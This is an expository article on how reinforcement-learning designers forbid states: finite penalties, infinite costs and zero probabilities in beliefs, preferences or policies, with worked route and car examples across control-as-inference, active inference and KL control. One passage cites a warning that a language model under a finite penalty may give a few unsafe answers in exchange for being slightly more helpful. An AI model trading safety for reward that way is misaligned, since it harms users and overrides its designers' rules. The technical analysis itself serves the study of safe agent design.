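# Forbidden states in reinforcement learning: zero probability, infinite cost or a large penalty

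## Rewards, probabilities and three ways to rule a state out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to events, such as one point for each can a robot picks up. A forbidden state is one that the designer wants the agent never to enter, such as a car having hit a wall or a walking robot having fallen over.

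Designers can forbid a state in one of three ways. A finite penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward when the agent enters the state. An infinite cost sets the reward for entering it to minus infinity. The third method, from probability theory, gives the state a probability of zero. The three are closely related, since a penalty can grow without limit and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but an agent can behave quite differently under each.

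### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The state describes the situation completely enough that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

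The agent tries to maximise the return G, the sum of all rewards to come. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting also shrinks future penalties, so a penalty 20 steps away counts about an eighth as much as an immediate one. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives −1 whenever the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The agent raises its return by postponing the fall, even if it cannot prevent it.

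The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state. Under a policy π it is

Vπ(s) = the average of G over all futures that start in s and follow π.

The best value that any policy can reach, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A penalty in one state therefore affects decisions made much earlier. The penalty lowers the value of every action that might lead there, in proportion to the probability of arriving. If no better action is available, it also lowers the value of the earlier state.

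### Why listing the forbidden states is not enough

Suppose a car is heading for a wall on a road divided into cells. At each step the agent can raise the car's speed by one cell per step, hold it, or lower it by one, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. From speed 5, full braking carries the car another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells, so it can stop just short of a wall 11 cells ahead. If the wall is 10 cells ahead, the car will crash whatever the agent does, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

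Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a similar picture, a car that can no longer brake in time for a pedestrian, and call such states irrecoverable. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call them unviable. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid the forbidden states for ever:

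K = { s : under some policy, the probability of being in a forbidden state is 0 at every later time }

The kernel contains every state in which d > v(v − 1)/2, where d is the number of cells the car has left to the wall and v is its speed.

The edge of the kernel can be far from the wall. The car is safe at speed 5 with 20 cells to go. If the agent accelerates, the car will be at speed 6 with 14 cells to go, but it needs 15 to brake. A rule that only checks whether the next state is forbidden would allow that action. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller that only avoids the failure states at each step may reach a position where it can no longer avoid them. Their example is a robot driving on a shelf. The shelf is the viability kernel, the floor is the forbidden state, and a robot in mid-air is unviable even though it has not broken yet.

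Designers can usually list the forbidden states but seldom know the kernel, because it depends on how the whole system moves. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask designers only for the list. They also assume that from any irrecoverable state, a violation must follow within some fixed number of steps. A planner that looks that many steps ahead can then detect irrecoverable states. For a car, the planner has to look ahead by the time it takes to stop.

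All three papers work with systems in which an action has only one possible result. When results are random, there is also an intermediate case, a state from which the agent will probably avoid forbidden states but cannot guarantee it. Such a state lies outside the kernel as defined above, which requires avoidance with probability one.

### The three encodings

With a finite penalty, the agent receives r − C instead of r on entering a forbidden state, where C is a positive number that the designer chooses. Papers differ on how often the penalty applies. *Safe Value Functions* applies it once. Thomas and colleagues make the forbidden state a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step forever, for a total discounted penalty of C/(1 − γ). Their experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes the total 100C, so a value of C is hard to interpret without knowing which convention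 applies.

An infinite cost replaces C with infinity. Rewards are ordinary numbers in the textbook definition, so this is strictly outside it, but control theorists use infinite costs to write constraints. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, note that requiring a path to end at a given point is equivalent to setting the final reward to zero at that point and minus infinity everywhere else. Any path that breaks the rule then has a return of minus infinity, and no other reward along the way can make up for it. Discounting doesn't change this, since a fraction of infinity is still infinity.

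Zero probability is a natural way to rule a state out when researchers already describe behaviour with probability distributions. An action mask, for instance, sets the probability of listed actions to zero before the agent chooses. In active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, the designer uses a preference distribution to specify which outcomes the agent should bring about. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares "hard" preferences, which put most of the probability on one goal square of a maze, with "soft" ones, which spread it more evenly. A designer can forbid a square by giving it zero probability.

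### Reward as the logarithm of a probability

To translate between rewards and probabilities, treat the reward as a logarithm:

r = log p, and so p = exp(r)

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) builds a theory of control on this formula. It adds to each time step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal" and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r). The agent then computes which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal.

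| Reward | exp(reward) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.37 |
| −5 | 0.0067 |
| −10 | 0.000045 |
| −100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| −∞ | 0 |

No finite reward gives the zero probability in the last row. A penalty of 100 makes the probability too small to matter in practice, but still above zero.

The same arithmetic applies to whole sequences of states and actions. In Levine's model, the probability of a sequence is proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, a single reward of minus infinity gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

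The formula needs rewards of zero or less, since a probability cannot exceed 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same restriction. If rewards have an upper limit, the designer need only subtract that limit from every reward to satisfy it. *Active inference* (2019) describes a similar translation, in which a reward function can serve as the logarithm of a preference distribution and vice versa, and only differences between rewards matter.

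Under this translation, a ban reduces an outcome's probability to exactly 0, while a finite penalty only lowers it. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before any reward applies, and the designer wants to avoid the last. Blumenthal and colleagues describe the general method, an "exponential tilt", which multiplies each probability by exp(reward) and rescales the results so that they total 1. With a reward of minus infinity on the last outcome, the probabilities become 0.625, 0.375 and 0. These are the ordinary conditional probabilities given that the last outcome did not happen. With a penalty of 5 instead, the last outcome keeps a probability of about 0.0017. In both cases the other two stay in the ratio 5 to 3.

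Translating rewards into probabilities with exp(r) is a modelling choice, and Levine grants that the exponential may look arbitrary at first. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that exp(r) is not a valid estimate of the probability that an action is optimal. Algorithms that rely on it can fail even on simple problems of choosing among a few options with unknown payoffs, where they underestimate the probability that the best action is best. This is a serious objection to using exp(r) to guide exploration, but it does not affect the algebra that links a reward of minus infinity to a probability of zero.

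### Temperature and KL divergence

Many agents keep some randomness in their choices on purpose. Temperature, written α, sets how much. Massiani and colleagues have the agent maximise its return plus α times the entropy of its policy, where entropy is a measure of randomness. The best policy then has this form:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the value of future randomness, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If two actions differ in value by 1, an agent at temperature 10 chooses almost evenly between them, about 52 to 48. At temperature 1 it takes the better action 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.1 it takes the better action about 22,000 times as often as the other. Levine notes that as the temperature α approaches zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which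 maximises reward alone.

At any temperature above zero, every action with a finite value has some probability of being chosen. Only a mask or a value of minus infinity rules an action out completely. Lowering the temperature to zero also produces zero probabilities, but not only for forbidden states. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes this limit, in which preferences give probability only to the outcomes with the highest reward. A harmless second-best outcome then has zero probability, just as a disaster does.

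KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical, and otherwise its size depends on their order. If p gives two outcomes 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then D(p‖q) is 0.51 and D(q‖p) is 0.37. Blumenthal and colleagues relate the divergence to sampling. The probability that N samples from q look like draws from p falls off roughly as exp(−N × D(p‖q)). For 100 draws in this example, that is about exp(−51).

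Now suppose q assigns the second outcome a probability of zero and p assigns it 0.1. D(p‖q) is infinite because q can never produce an outcome that p sometimes does, but D(q‖p) is only about 0.11. A zero in the preferred distribution can therefore make the divergence infinite or leave it small, depending on which distribution comes first.

In control, the divergence is usually taken from the agent's own behaviour to the preferred distribution. Levine shows that, when actions have deterministic results, minimising the divergence from the agent's behaviour to the distribution defined by exp(reward) is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus entropy. In active inference, the divergence from the agent's predicted outcomes to its preferred ones is called risk. With this order, if the preferred distribution gives a forbidden state zero probability, any plan with some chance of entering that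 state has an infinite divergence.

### The trouble with choosing a penalty by hand

A finite penalty is the easiest encoding to add to an existing system, but its size is usually a guess. In one example from *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), the designer wants a neural network in which at least half the parameters are zero. Searching for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the constraint directly needed one.

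The other complaint is that any finite penalty changes the meaning of the rule, because enough reward can make up for entering the forbidden state. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever it runs its battery flat and someone has to rescue it, so collecting three cans offsets one rescue. Ramirez and colleagues warn that if a penalty replaces a ban on unsafe answers, a language model may give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful. Lowering the penalty later relaxes the rule, though the change can look like routine tuning.

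A finite penalty can be larger than anything the agent could gain by incurring it. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that such a size, the penalty threshold, exists for deterministic systems in which failure follows within a bounded time. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt methods that penalize only violations, and a penalty for entering a forbidden state is close to that kind. The case against finite penalties is therefore mostly practical here, because the designer rarely has the information to calculate a sufficient size, though one may exist.

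### The two routes

An example with a single decision lets us compare the encodings on the same numbers. An agent chooses between two routes. The short route has a 1% chance of leading to a forbidden state, where the reward is 0, and otherwise gives a reward of 10. The long route gives a reward of 6 and never leads to the forbidden state.

| Route | Outcome | Probability | Pay | Reward with a finite penalty | Reward with an infinite cost |
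|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Arrives | 99% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Short | Enters the forbidden state | 1% | 0 | −C | −∞ |
| Long | Arrives | 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A preference distribution that forbids the state assigns zero probability to the middle row and divides all the probability between the other two. The discount factor has no effect because there is only one decision and one reward. The fork is inside the viability kernel, since the long route is certain to avoid the forbidden state. The short route is outside the kernel from the first step, even though 99 trips in 100 avoid that state. The agent chooses only the route, and once it has taken the short one, it cannot change the 1% chance of reaching the forbidden state.

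## What a zero probability means: belief, preference or banned action

A designer can handle a forbidden state by putting a zero probability in the agent's belief prior, its preference distribution or its policy. The belief prior holds the agent's predictions before it has seen any evidence, so a zero there means that the state cannot occur. A zero in the preference distribution means that the state must not occur, and a zero in the policy bans an action. At the fork between the two routes, a zero in the beliefs makes the agent take the short route, which has a 1% chance of the forbidden state. A zero in the policy makes it take the long route. A zero in the preferences usually does too, but the result depends on how the agent compares its preferences with its predictions.

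### A zero in the beliefs

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief. For a hypothesis H and data X,

p(H | X) = p(H) × p(X | H) / p(X)

If the prior p(H) is zero, the posterior probability of H is zero whatever the data. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of a person who is certain that Jupiter has no moons. That person may see no need to look through a telescope, or may look, see bright spots and dismiss them as an optical illusion. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

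Suppose an agent is certain that the short route is safe, and its sensors falsely report the forbidden state once in 10,000 trips. It will treat every report as a false alarm, even after a million reports. A second agent starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the route is risky, meaning that each trip has a 1% chance of entering the forbidden state. A report is about 100 times as likely if the route is risky, so each one multiplies the odds that it is risky by about 100. Three reports in quick succession bring the second agent to about even odds, and a fourth makes it nearly sure that the route is risky.

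A zero in the beliefs also cancels any penalty. The agent that is certain of safety calculates the expected reward of the short route as

1 × 10 + 0 × (−C) = 10

for every penalty C. An infinite cost makes no difference, because by the usual convention an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an average. A designer who sets an infinite cost and also writes a zero in the beliefs, perhaps hoping to be doubly safe, has removed the agent's only reason to take the long route.

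Designers sometimes want an agent to disregard an event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, present ways to make an agent behave as if a particular event could never happen, which they call "effective disbelief". A forbidden state requires the opposite, because an agent has to expect a danger in order to avoid it.

### A zero in the preferences

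Writers on active inference often call preferences "priors", which makes a preference of zero easy to confuse with a belief of zero. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, describe preferences as a fixed prior over desired outcomes, which the agent conditions on but doesn't update. Permanence is a fault in a belief of zero, but the designer wants it in a preference of zero because a forbidden state should stay forbidden however often the agent observes it.

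The two zeros also act differently in the arithmetic. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, turn returns into a probability distribution q by taking exponentials and dividing by their total, Z. The expected return is then

Σ p(x) log q(x) + log Z

where p holds the agent's predictions and q its preferences. Each outcome contributes p(x) × log q(x). If p(x) is zero, the contribution is zero and the outcome drops out of the decision. If q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, the contribution is minus infinity and decides the matter alone.

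A change in an agent's beliefs can often be offset by a change in its preferences. An expected value multiplies a probability by a return, so raising one and lowering the other can leave every choice unchanged. Rosas and colleagues describe a family of such exchanges. Each multiplies the probability of an outcome by some function of its return, rescales the result, and divides the return by the same function. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell which version the agent is using. But the function has to be positive for every outcome, so these exchanges cannot change whether a probability is zero.

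Frameworks differ in how cleanly they separate belief from preference. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare active inference with control as inference, the approach that uses Levine's yes-or-no "optimality" variable. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and puts the goals in that variable. Active inference puts the goals into the agent's model, which then tends to predict that the agent will get what it prefers. They argue that active inference loses a degree of freedom as a result.

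A designer who forbids a state in active inference should keep Q, the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts under a plan, separate from P*, the distribution of outcomes it prefers. If the agent used P* as its forecast, the zero probability would become a belief that the forbidden state never happens.

### A zero in the policy

An action mask at the fork sets the probability of taking the short route to zero. The agent then takes the long route regardless of what it believes about the forbidden state or what reward it expects there.

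However, the designer has to know which actions to mask, because entering a forbidden state is not an action. At the fork, the agent chooses a route and chance determines whether it reaches the forbidden state, so the designer can only mask the choice of a route that might lead there. For the car approaching a wall, the mask has to cover accelerating at speed 5 with 20 cells left, because that action takes the car out of the viability kernel.

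A designer can also write the zero into a reference policy π₀, which describes how the agent would act by default. In the version of the Bellman equation that Rosas and colleagues give for this case, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π₀(a | s) exp( β Q(s, a) )

where β is one divided by the temperature. If π₀ gives an action zero probability, that action's term vanishes, even if its value Q(s, a) is the highest of all.

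Such a zero can be as permanent as one in a belief prior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes EM control methods, which improve a policy in rounds. In each round, the algorithm multiplies the old probability of every action by the exponential of its value divided by the temperature, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Zero times any number is zero, so with exact updates a banned action keeps probability zero, even if the agent later learns that it is harmless.

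### Infinite risk in active inference

An active-inference agent scores each plan by its expected free energy and prefers low scores. One standard way to write the score is

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = D(Q‖P*) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P*(x) )

Ambiguity is the average uncertainty of the observations in the states that the agent expects to visit. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses this definition for an agent that searches a grid for food. In this task, ambiguity takes only two values, and one is zero because an observation made at a food source settles whether food is there.

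To apply the formula to the two routes, let P* give each safe arrival a probability in proportion to exp(reward). Arriving by the short route then gets 0.982, arriving by the long route gets 0.018, and the forbidden state gets 0. The risk of each route is

short: 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.982) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0) = infinity

long: 1 × log(1 / 0.018) = 4.02

The agent takes the long route, although P* gives that arrival a probability of less than 2%. The short route's risk would still be infinite even if it led to the forbidden state only once in a billion trips.

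The other part of the score, ambiguity, cannot offset an infinite risk, because it lies between 0 and log n when there are n possible observations. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) also writes the score as a preference for particular observations plus a bonus for information about hidden states. That bonus also has an upper limit if the number of hidden states is finite, so it can never be large enough to make an agent enter the forbidden state.

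Information gain can outweigh a finite penalty. Kandemir and Çelikok note that active inference adds information to reward at an exchange rate, called the precision, which the core theory does not specify. At a rate of one to one, finding out which of 150 equally likely possibilities is true is worth log 150, or 5.01, which is slightly more than a penalty of 5.

### Preferences over observations

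Agents often cannot see the state directly, so a designer may want to specify preferences over observations instead. But *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that in one common setting, the preferences over observations must equal the distribution obtained by applying the observation model to the preferences over states. Otherwise, the model contains two incompatible distributions over the same observation.

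Suppose an alarm sounds 95% of the time in the forbidden state and 2% of the time in the safe one. A designer who gives the safe state a preference of 1 and the forbidden state 0 implicitly gives the alarm a preference of 0.02. Other preferences over the two states can raise that number to as much as 0.95, but none can lower it to zero. In general, an observation has zero preference only if no state with positive preference produces it.

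Some software nevertheless works with observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes an implementation that approximates the risk over states with a risk over outcomes, using the logarithm of a list of preferences. If a designer set the alarm's entry in that list to zero, the false alarms would make the risk of every plan infinite, and the agent could not rank the plans by risk.

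### Hard and soft goals in a maze

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* tests how sharply a preference distribution should single out the goal. It compares four kinds of agent that have to reach one square on a grid. The agents have hard or soft preferences, with or without goal shaping, which adds intermediate goals. Agents with goal shaping performed best overall but learned less about how their actions change the environment.

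The experiment is useful for comparing goals, but it does not test forbidden states, because it measures whether the agents reach a goal and not whether they keep out of a forbidden square. The "hard" preferences also give the other squares a tiny but nonzero probability, which can reverse the choice at the fork. With 10⁻¹⁶ in place of zero, the risk of the short route falls from infinity to about 0.33, below the long route's 4.02.

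### Working back from success

Control as inference handles the same zero differently. The agent infers which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. The most direct way is exact conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule to everything in the model, including chance events.

For a single action, the probability of success is the average of exp(value) over the states it might lead to. Taking the logarithm gives a score for the action. With a reward for the action itself and a temperature τ, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* writes the rule as

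Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp( V(s′) / τ )

At temperature 1, with an infinite cost on the forbidden state, the scores of the two routes are

short: log( 0.99 × exp(10) + 0.01 × exp(−∞) ) = 10 + log 0.99 = 9.99

long: log( 1 × exp(6) ) = 6

The infinite cost has become a deduction of 0.01. The agent chooses between the two routes in proportion to the exponentials of their scores, so it favours the short route by about 54 to 1. (The model needs rewards of zero or less, but subtracting 10 from both routes' rewards meets that requirement without changing the ratio.)

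The size of the penalty hardly matters, because raising it from zero to infinity lowers the short route's score by less than a millionth. The agent would favour the short route until the chance of the forbidden state passed 98%, when 10 + log(1 − chance) drops below 6.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to trips that have already happened. Suppose 1,000 travellers take each route, and an interviewer later meets only those who arrived, 990 from the short route and 1,000 from the long one. The interviewer learns almost nothing about a traveller's route from the fact that they avoided the forbidden state. Every traveller the interviewer meets from the short route had a safe trip, so an agent that plans with these revised odds treats the short route as certain to succeed.

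Levine explains that exact conditioning changes the environment's dynamics as well as the agent's actions, so the resulting policy assumes more control over chance than is realistic in most problems. The agent may then take an extremely risky action if it has any chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* regards this optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

Repeating the decision makes the problem worse. An agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 37% chance of avoiding the forbidden state throughout, but exact conditioning at temperature 1 deducts only about 1 from the total score, so a gain of just over 0.01 per trip is enough to offset it. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the short route's score is 10 + τ log 0.99, which rises towards 10 as τ falls. In the limit, the agent chooses as if the best outcome with a nonzero probability were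 certain.

Agents that learn from records can make the same mistake. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns to predict actions from past behaviour and the return that followed. The operator asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) shows that this can fail badly when outcomes are random, because a past run may have earned its return by luck. At the fork, every record with a return of 10 comes from the short route, so asking for 10 selects the short route.

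Paster's remedy, ESPER, groups the records into clusters and conditions on a cluster's average return, which does not depend on the luck of a single run. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a random opponent, the agent's return matched the requested return much more closely. If the clusters separated the two routes, the average for the short one would include its failures and any infinite cost assigned to them.

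### Keeping the true odds

Fixed-dynamics inference corrects the problem inside control as inference. The agent infers only its own actions, and chance events keep their true probabilities. The score of an action is then its reward plus the ordinary average of the values that follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

short: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

long: 6

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the agent takes the long route every time. Because the designer assigned zero probability to an outcome, the policy assigns zero probability to the short route, and nobody has to list that route as a banned action.

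Millidge and colleagues trace the difference between the two methods to the state divergence, a term in the quantity the agent minimises. It measures how far the states the agent infers depart from those its model predicts. If the agent can revise its predictions as well as its actions, it can take the short route and move the 1% probability of the forbidden state over to safe arrival. This adds log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, to the state divergence and removes an infinite loss. The route then scores 10 − 0.01 = 9.99, the same as under exact conditioning. Levine's correction requires the inferred states to follow the true dynamics, which removes the state divergence and prevents the agent from shifting probability away from the forbidden state in this way.

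Rosas and colleagues put both methods into one Bellman equation, with one parameter for the agent's actions and another for chance events. The chance parameter β replaces the ordinary average over outcomes with

(1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp( β V(s′) )

The expression equals the ordinary average at β = 0 and approaches the worst case as β goes to minus infinity. The table compares the resulting score of the short route with the long route's score of 6.

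| Chance parameter β | Meaning | Forbidden state worth −10 | Forbidden state worth −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Best case | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Exact conditioning at temperature 1 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| 0 | Fixed dynamics | 9.8 | −∞ |
| −1 | Averse to risk | −5.4 | −∞ |
| −∞ | Worst case | −10 | −∞ |

An infinite cost therefore acts as a strict ban only when the chance parameter is zero or negative. At any positive value, the short route has a finite score, so enough reward can make up for the danger. With a penalty of 10, a risk-neutral agent still takes the short route, while a risk-averse one avoids it.

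Fixing the dynamics does not account for an agent's uncertainty about them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, give an example with one safe action that gives a reward of 1, one unknown action that always gives 2 or always gives −2, and many others that give slightly less than 1. An agent that will choose many times should try the unknown action once and then stick with the best action. But if the agent considers both cases equally likely, standard inference methods use the unknown action's average reward, which is 0, and so seldom try it. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the probability of being "optimal" in these methods generally has little to do with the agent's uncertainty about which action is best.

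If the bad case were a forbidden state with infinite cost, any nonzero probability of it would make the average minus infinity, and the agent would never try the action. The agent would ignore the danger only if it gave the bad case a probability of exactly zero, so the actions that an infinite cost rules out depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent that followed Cromwell's rule would also give the long route a small chance of reaching the forbidden state, so it would have no acceptable action left.

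### When the agent controls the transitions

The optimism of exact conditioning is justified in KL control. There, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, rather than choosing among actions with uncertain results, and it incurs a cost for departing from what the system would do on its own. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, write the total cost of a plan as the expected cost of the states it visits plus the KL divergence from the controlled to the uncontrolled behaviour. The best plan is the uncontrolled distribution over paths, multiplied by exp(−state cost) and rescaled.

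Let c(x) be the cost of state x, p₀(x′ | x) the uncontrolled dynamics, and v(x) the lowest total cost that the agent can expect from x. For each state the agent chooses a distribution u over next states:

v(x) = c(x) + min over u of [ D(u‖p₀) + Σ u(x′) v(x′) ]

The minimum inside the brackets equals −log Σ p₀(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)). Defining z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which control theorists call the desirability of x, turns the equation into

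z(x) = exp(−c(x)) × Σ p₀(x′ | x) z(x′)

*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that this equation is linear. The ordinary Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, but here each desirability is a weighted sum of others. The equation can handle an infinite cost because exp(−∞) is 0, which gives a forbidden state z = 0. The optimal probability of moving to x′ is proportional to p₀(x′ | x) × z(x′), so the agent never moves into a state with zero desirability.

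In a row of five squares numbered 0 to 4, square 0 is forbidden and square 4 is the goal. Without control, a token moves one square left or right with equal probability, and the middle squares have zero cost. Under the linear equation, the desirability of each middle square is the average of its two neighbours' values.

| Square | Desirability z | Lowest cost v | Probability that the agent moves right |
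|---|---|---|---|
| 0, forbidden | 0 | ∞ | |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 4, goal | 1 | 0 | |

In this example, z is also the probability that the uncontrolled token reaches the goal before the forbidden square. The agent still moves left from square 2 a quarter of the time, because leaving the random movement unchanged has no cost and it can turn back at square 1 with certainty.

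That certainty depends on the agent fully controlling the move. If wind reversed one move in 20, the token would enter the forbidden square 5% of the time from square 1, which the calculation above does not account for. Papers state this assumption in different ways. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) lists the condition that the agent can specify the state transition directly, not just an action. According to *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016), the original formulation has no explicit actions at all. *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes it as the assumption that all the randomness in the system comes from noise in the control input. A shaking motor might fit that description, since the agent can push against the shaking through the same motor,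 but ice on the road would not.

Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems do not belong to this class. If the actions, their effects and their costs are fixed in advance, there may be no uncontrolled dynamics that put the problem into this form.

In KL control, the uncontrolled dynamics can also give a transition zero probability. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) calls these transitions "physically forbidden", but they are impossible moves, not moves that a designer wants to prevent. In one example from Kappen and colleagues, an agent stacks blocks and cannot take one from an empty stack. The agent can never choose such a move, because the divergence from the uncontrolled dynamics would be infinite.

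Since the best choice is proportional to p₀ × z, a transition gets zero probability whether p₀ is zero because it cannot happen or z is zero because it must not happen. The agent chooses transitions directly, so either kind of zero also makes the transition a banned action. All three meanings of zero therefore lead to the same behaviour in KL control. They lead to different behaviour once some of the randomness is outside the agent's control.

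Learning the desirabilities can still be dangerous. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* describes naive Z-learning, a simple algorithm that samples transitions from the uncontrolled dynamics. According to the paper, the method is slow because the agent wanders at random. On the five squares, a token that starts in the middle would also end half of its training runs in the forbidden square.

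Active inference is closely related to KL control. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* shows that expected free energy equals the KL control objective plus the ambiguity term. Yet the short route has infinite risk in active inference, while a KL controller could make it safe for a KL penalty of 0.01. This is because a KL controller can replace the odds of 99 to 1 with certainty, whereas an active-inference agent at the fork can only choose between two plans, and its prediction for the short route has to include the 1% chance of entering the forbidden state.

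### The order of the two distributions

The calculations so far put the agent's predictions Q first and the preferences P* second. To see what happens in the other order, count only two outcomes, arrival and the forbidden state. P* gives arrival a probability of 1 and the forbidden state 0, and the short route gives them 0.99 and 0.01:

D(Q‖P*) = 0.99 × log(0.99 / 1) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0) = infinity

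D(P*‖Q) = 1 × log(1 / 0.99) + 0 = 0.01

In the reversed order, P* supplies the weights, so the outcome with zero preference has zero weight and its term disappears. Only −log 0.99 remains, because the probability of arrival is 0.99 rather than 1.

| Chance of the forbidden state | D(Q‖P*) | D(P*‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | ∞ | 0.01 |
| 50% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 99% | ∞ | 4.6 |
| 100% | ∞ | ∞ |

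Exact conditioning makes the same 0.01 deduction for the same reason. After conditioning on success, an agent predicts certain arrival by the short route, which is P*. The divergence from that prediction to the true odds is D(P*‖Q).

The reversed order measures whether a plan can produce all the outcomes that the designer wants, and does little to discourage unwanted ones. If P* listed arrival by the short route and arrival by the long route as separate outcomes, D(P*‖Q) would be infinite for both routes, because neither can produce arrival by the other, and the perfectly safe route would score as badly as the risky one.

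Designers can adopt this order without noticing. In the EM control methods that *Reinforcement Learning* describes, the algorithm first computes an improved target policy and then fits a neural network to it by weighted maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability the network gives the target's actions. This is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the target to the network. If the target gives the short route zero probability and the network still gives it 1%, the remaining divergence is only 0.01, so removing the last 1% would barely improve the fit.

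Soft actor-critic, another algorithm in the same survey, puts the agent's policy first in the divergence. Its target gives each action a probability in proportion to the exponential of its value, so an action with a value of minus infinity has a target probability of zero, and any policy that might take it has an infinite divergence. This is the strict ban the designer wanted, provided that the policy can give an action zero probability. Policies for continuous actions such as steering angles often use a Gaussian, or bell curve, which gives every range of angles some probability. If any range has a value of minus infinity, the divergence is infinite for every bell curve, whether it is centred on the banned angles or far from them.

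## Infinite cost when every option carries some risk

Suppose the long route also has a small chance of leading to the forbidden state, one in a million. With an infinite cost, the expected rewards of the two routes are now

short: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

long: 0.999999 × 6 + 0.000001 × (−∞) = −∞

The short route is 10,000 times as dangerous, but the agent no longer has a reason to avoid it.

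### Ties at minus infinity

The tie follows from three premises:

1. Entering the forbidden state has a reward of minus infinity.
2. The agent ranks its options by expected reward.
3. Every option has a chance above zero of leading to the forbidden state.

All the options therefore have an expected reward of minus infinity, and every policy counts as optimal.

The third premise holds everywhere outside the viability kernel, so an infinite cost no longer helps the agent choose between actions once it leaves the kernel. Suppose a car has come too close to a wall on an icy road. Braking would prevent a crash nine times in ten and accelerating would certainly cause one, but both have an expected reward of minus infinity. An agent that follows Cromwell's rule always has this problem, because it gives every action some probability of leading to a forbidden state.

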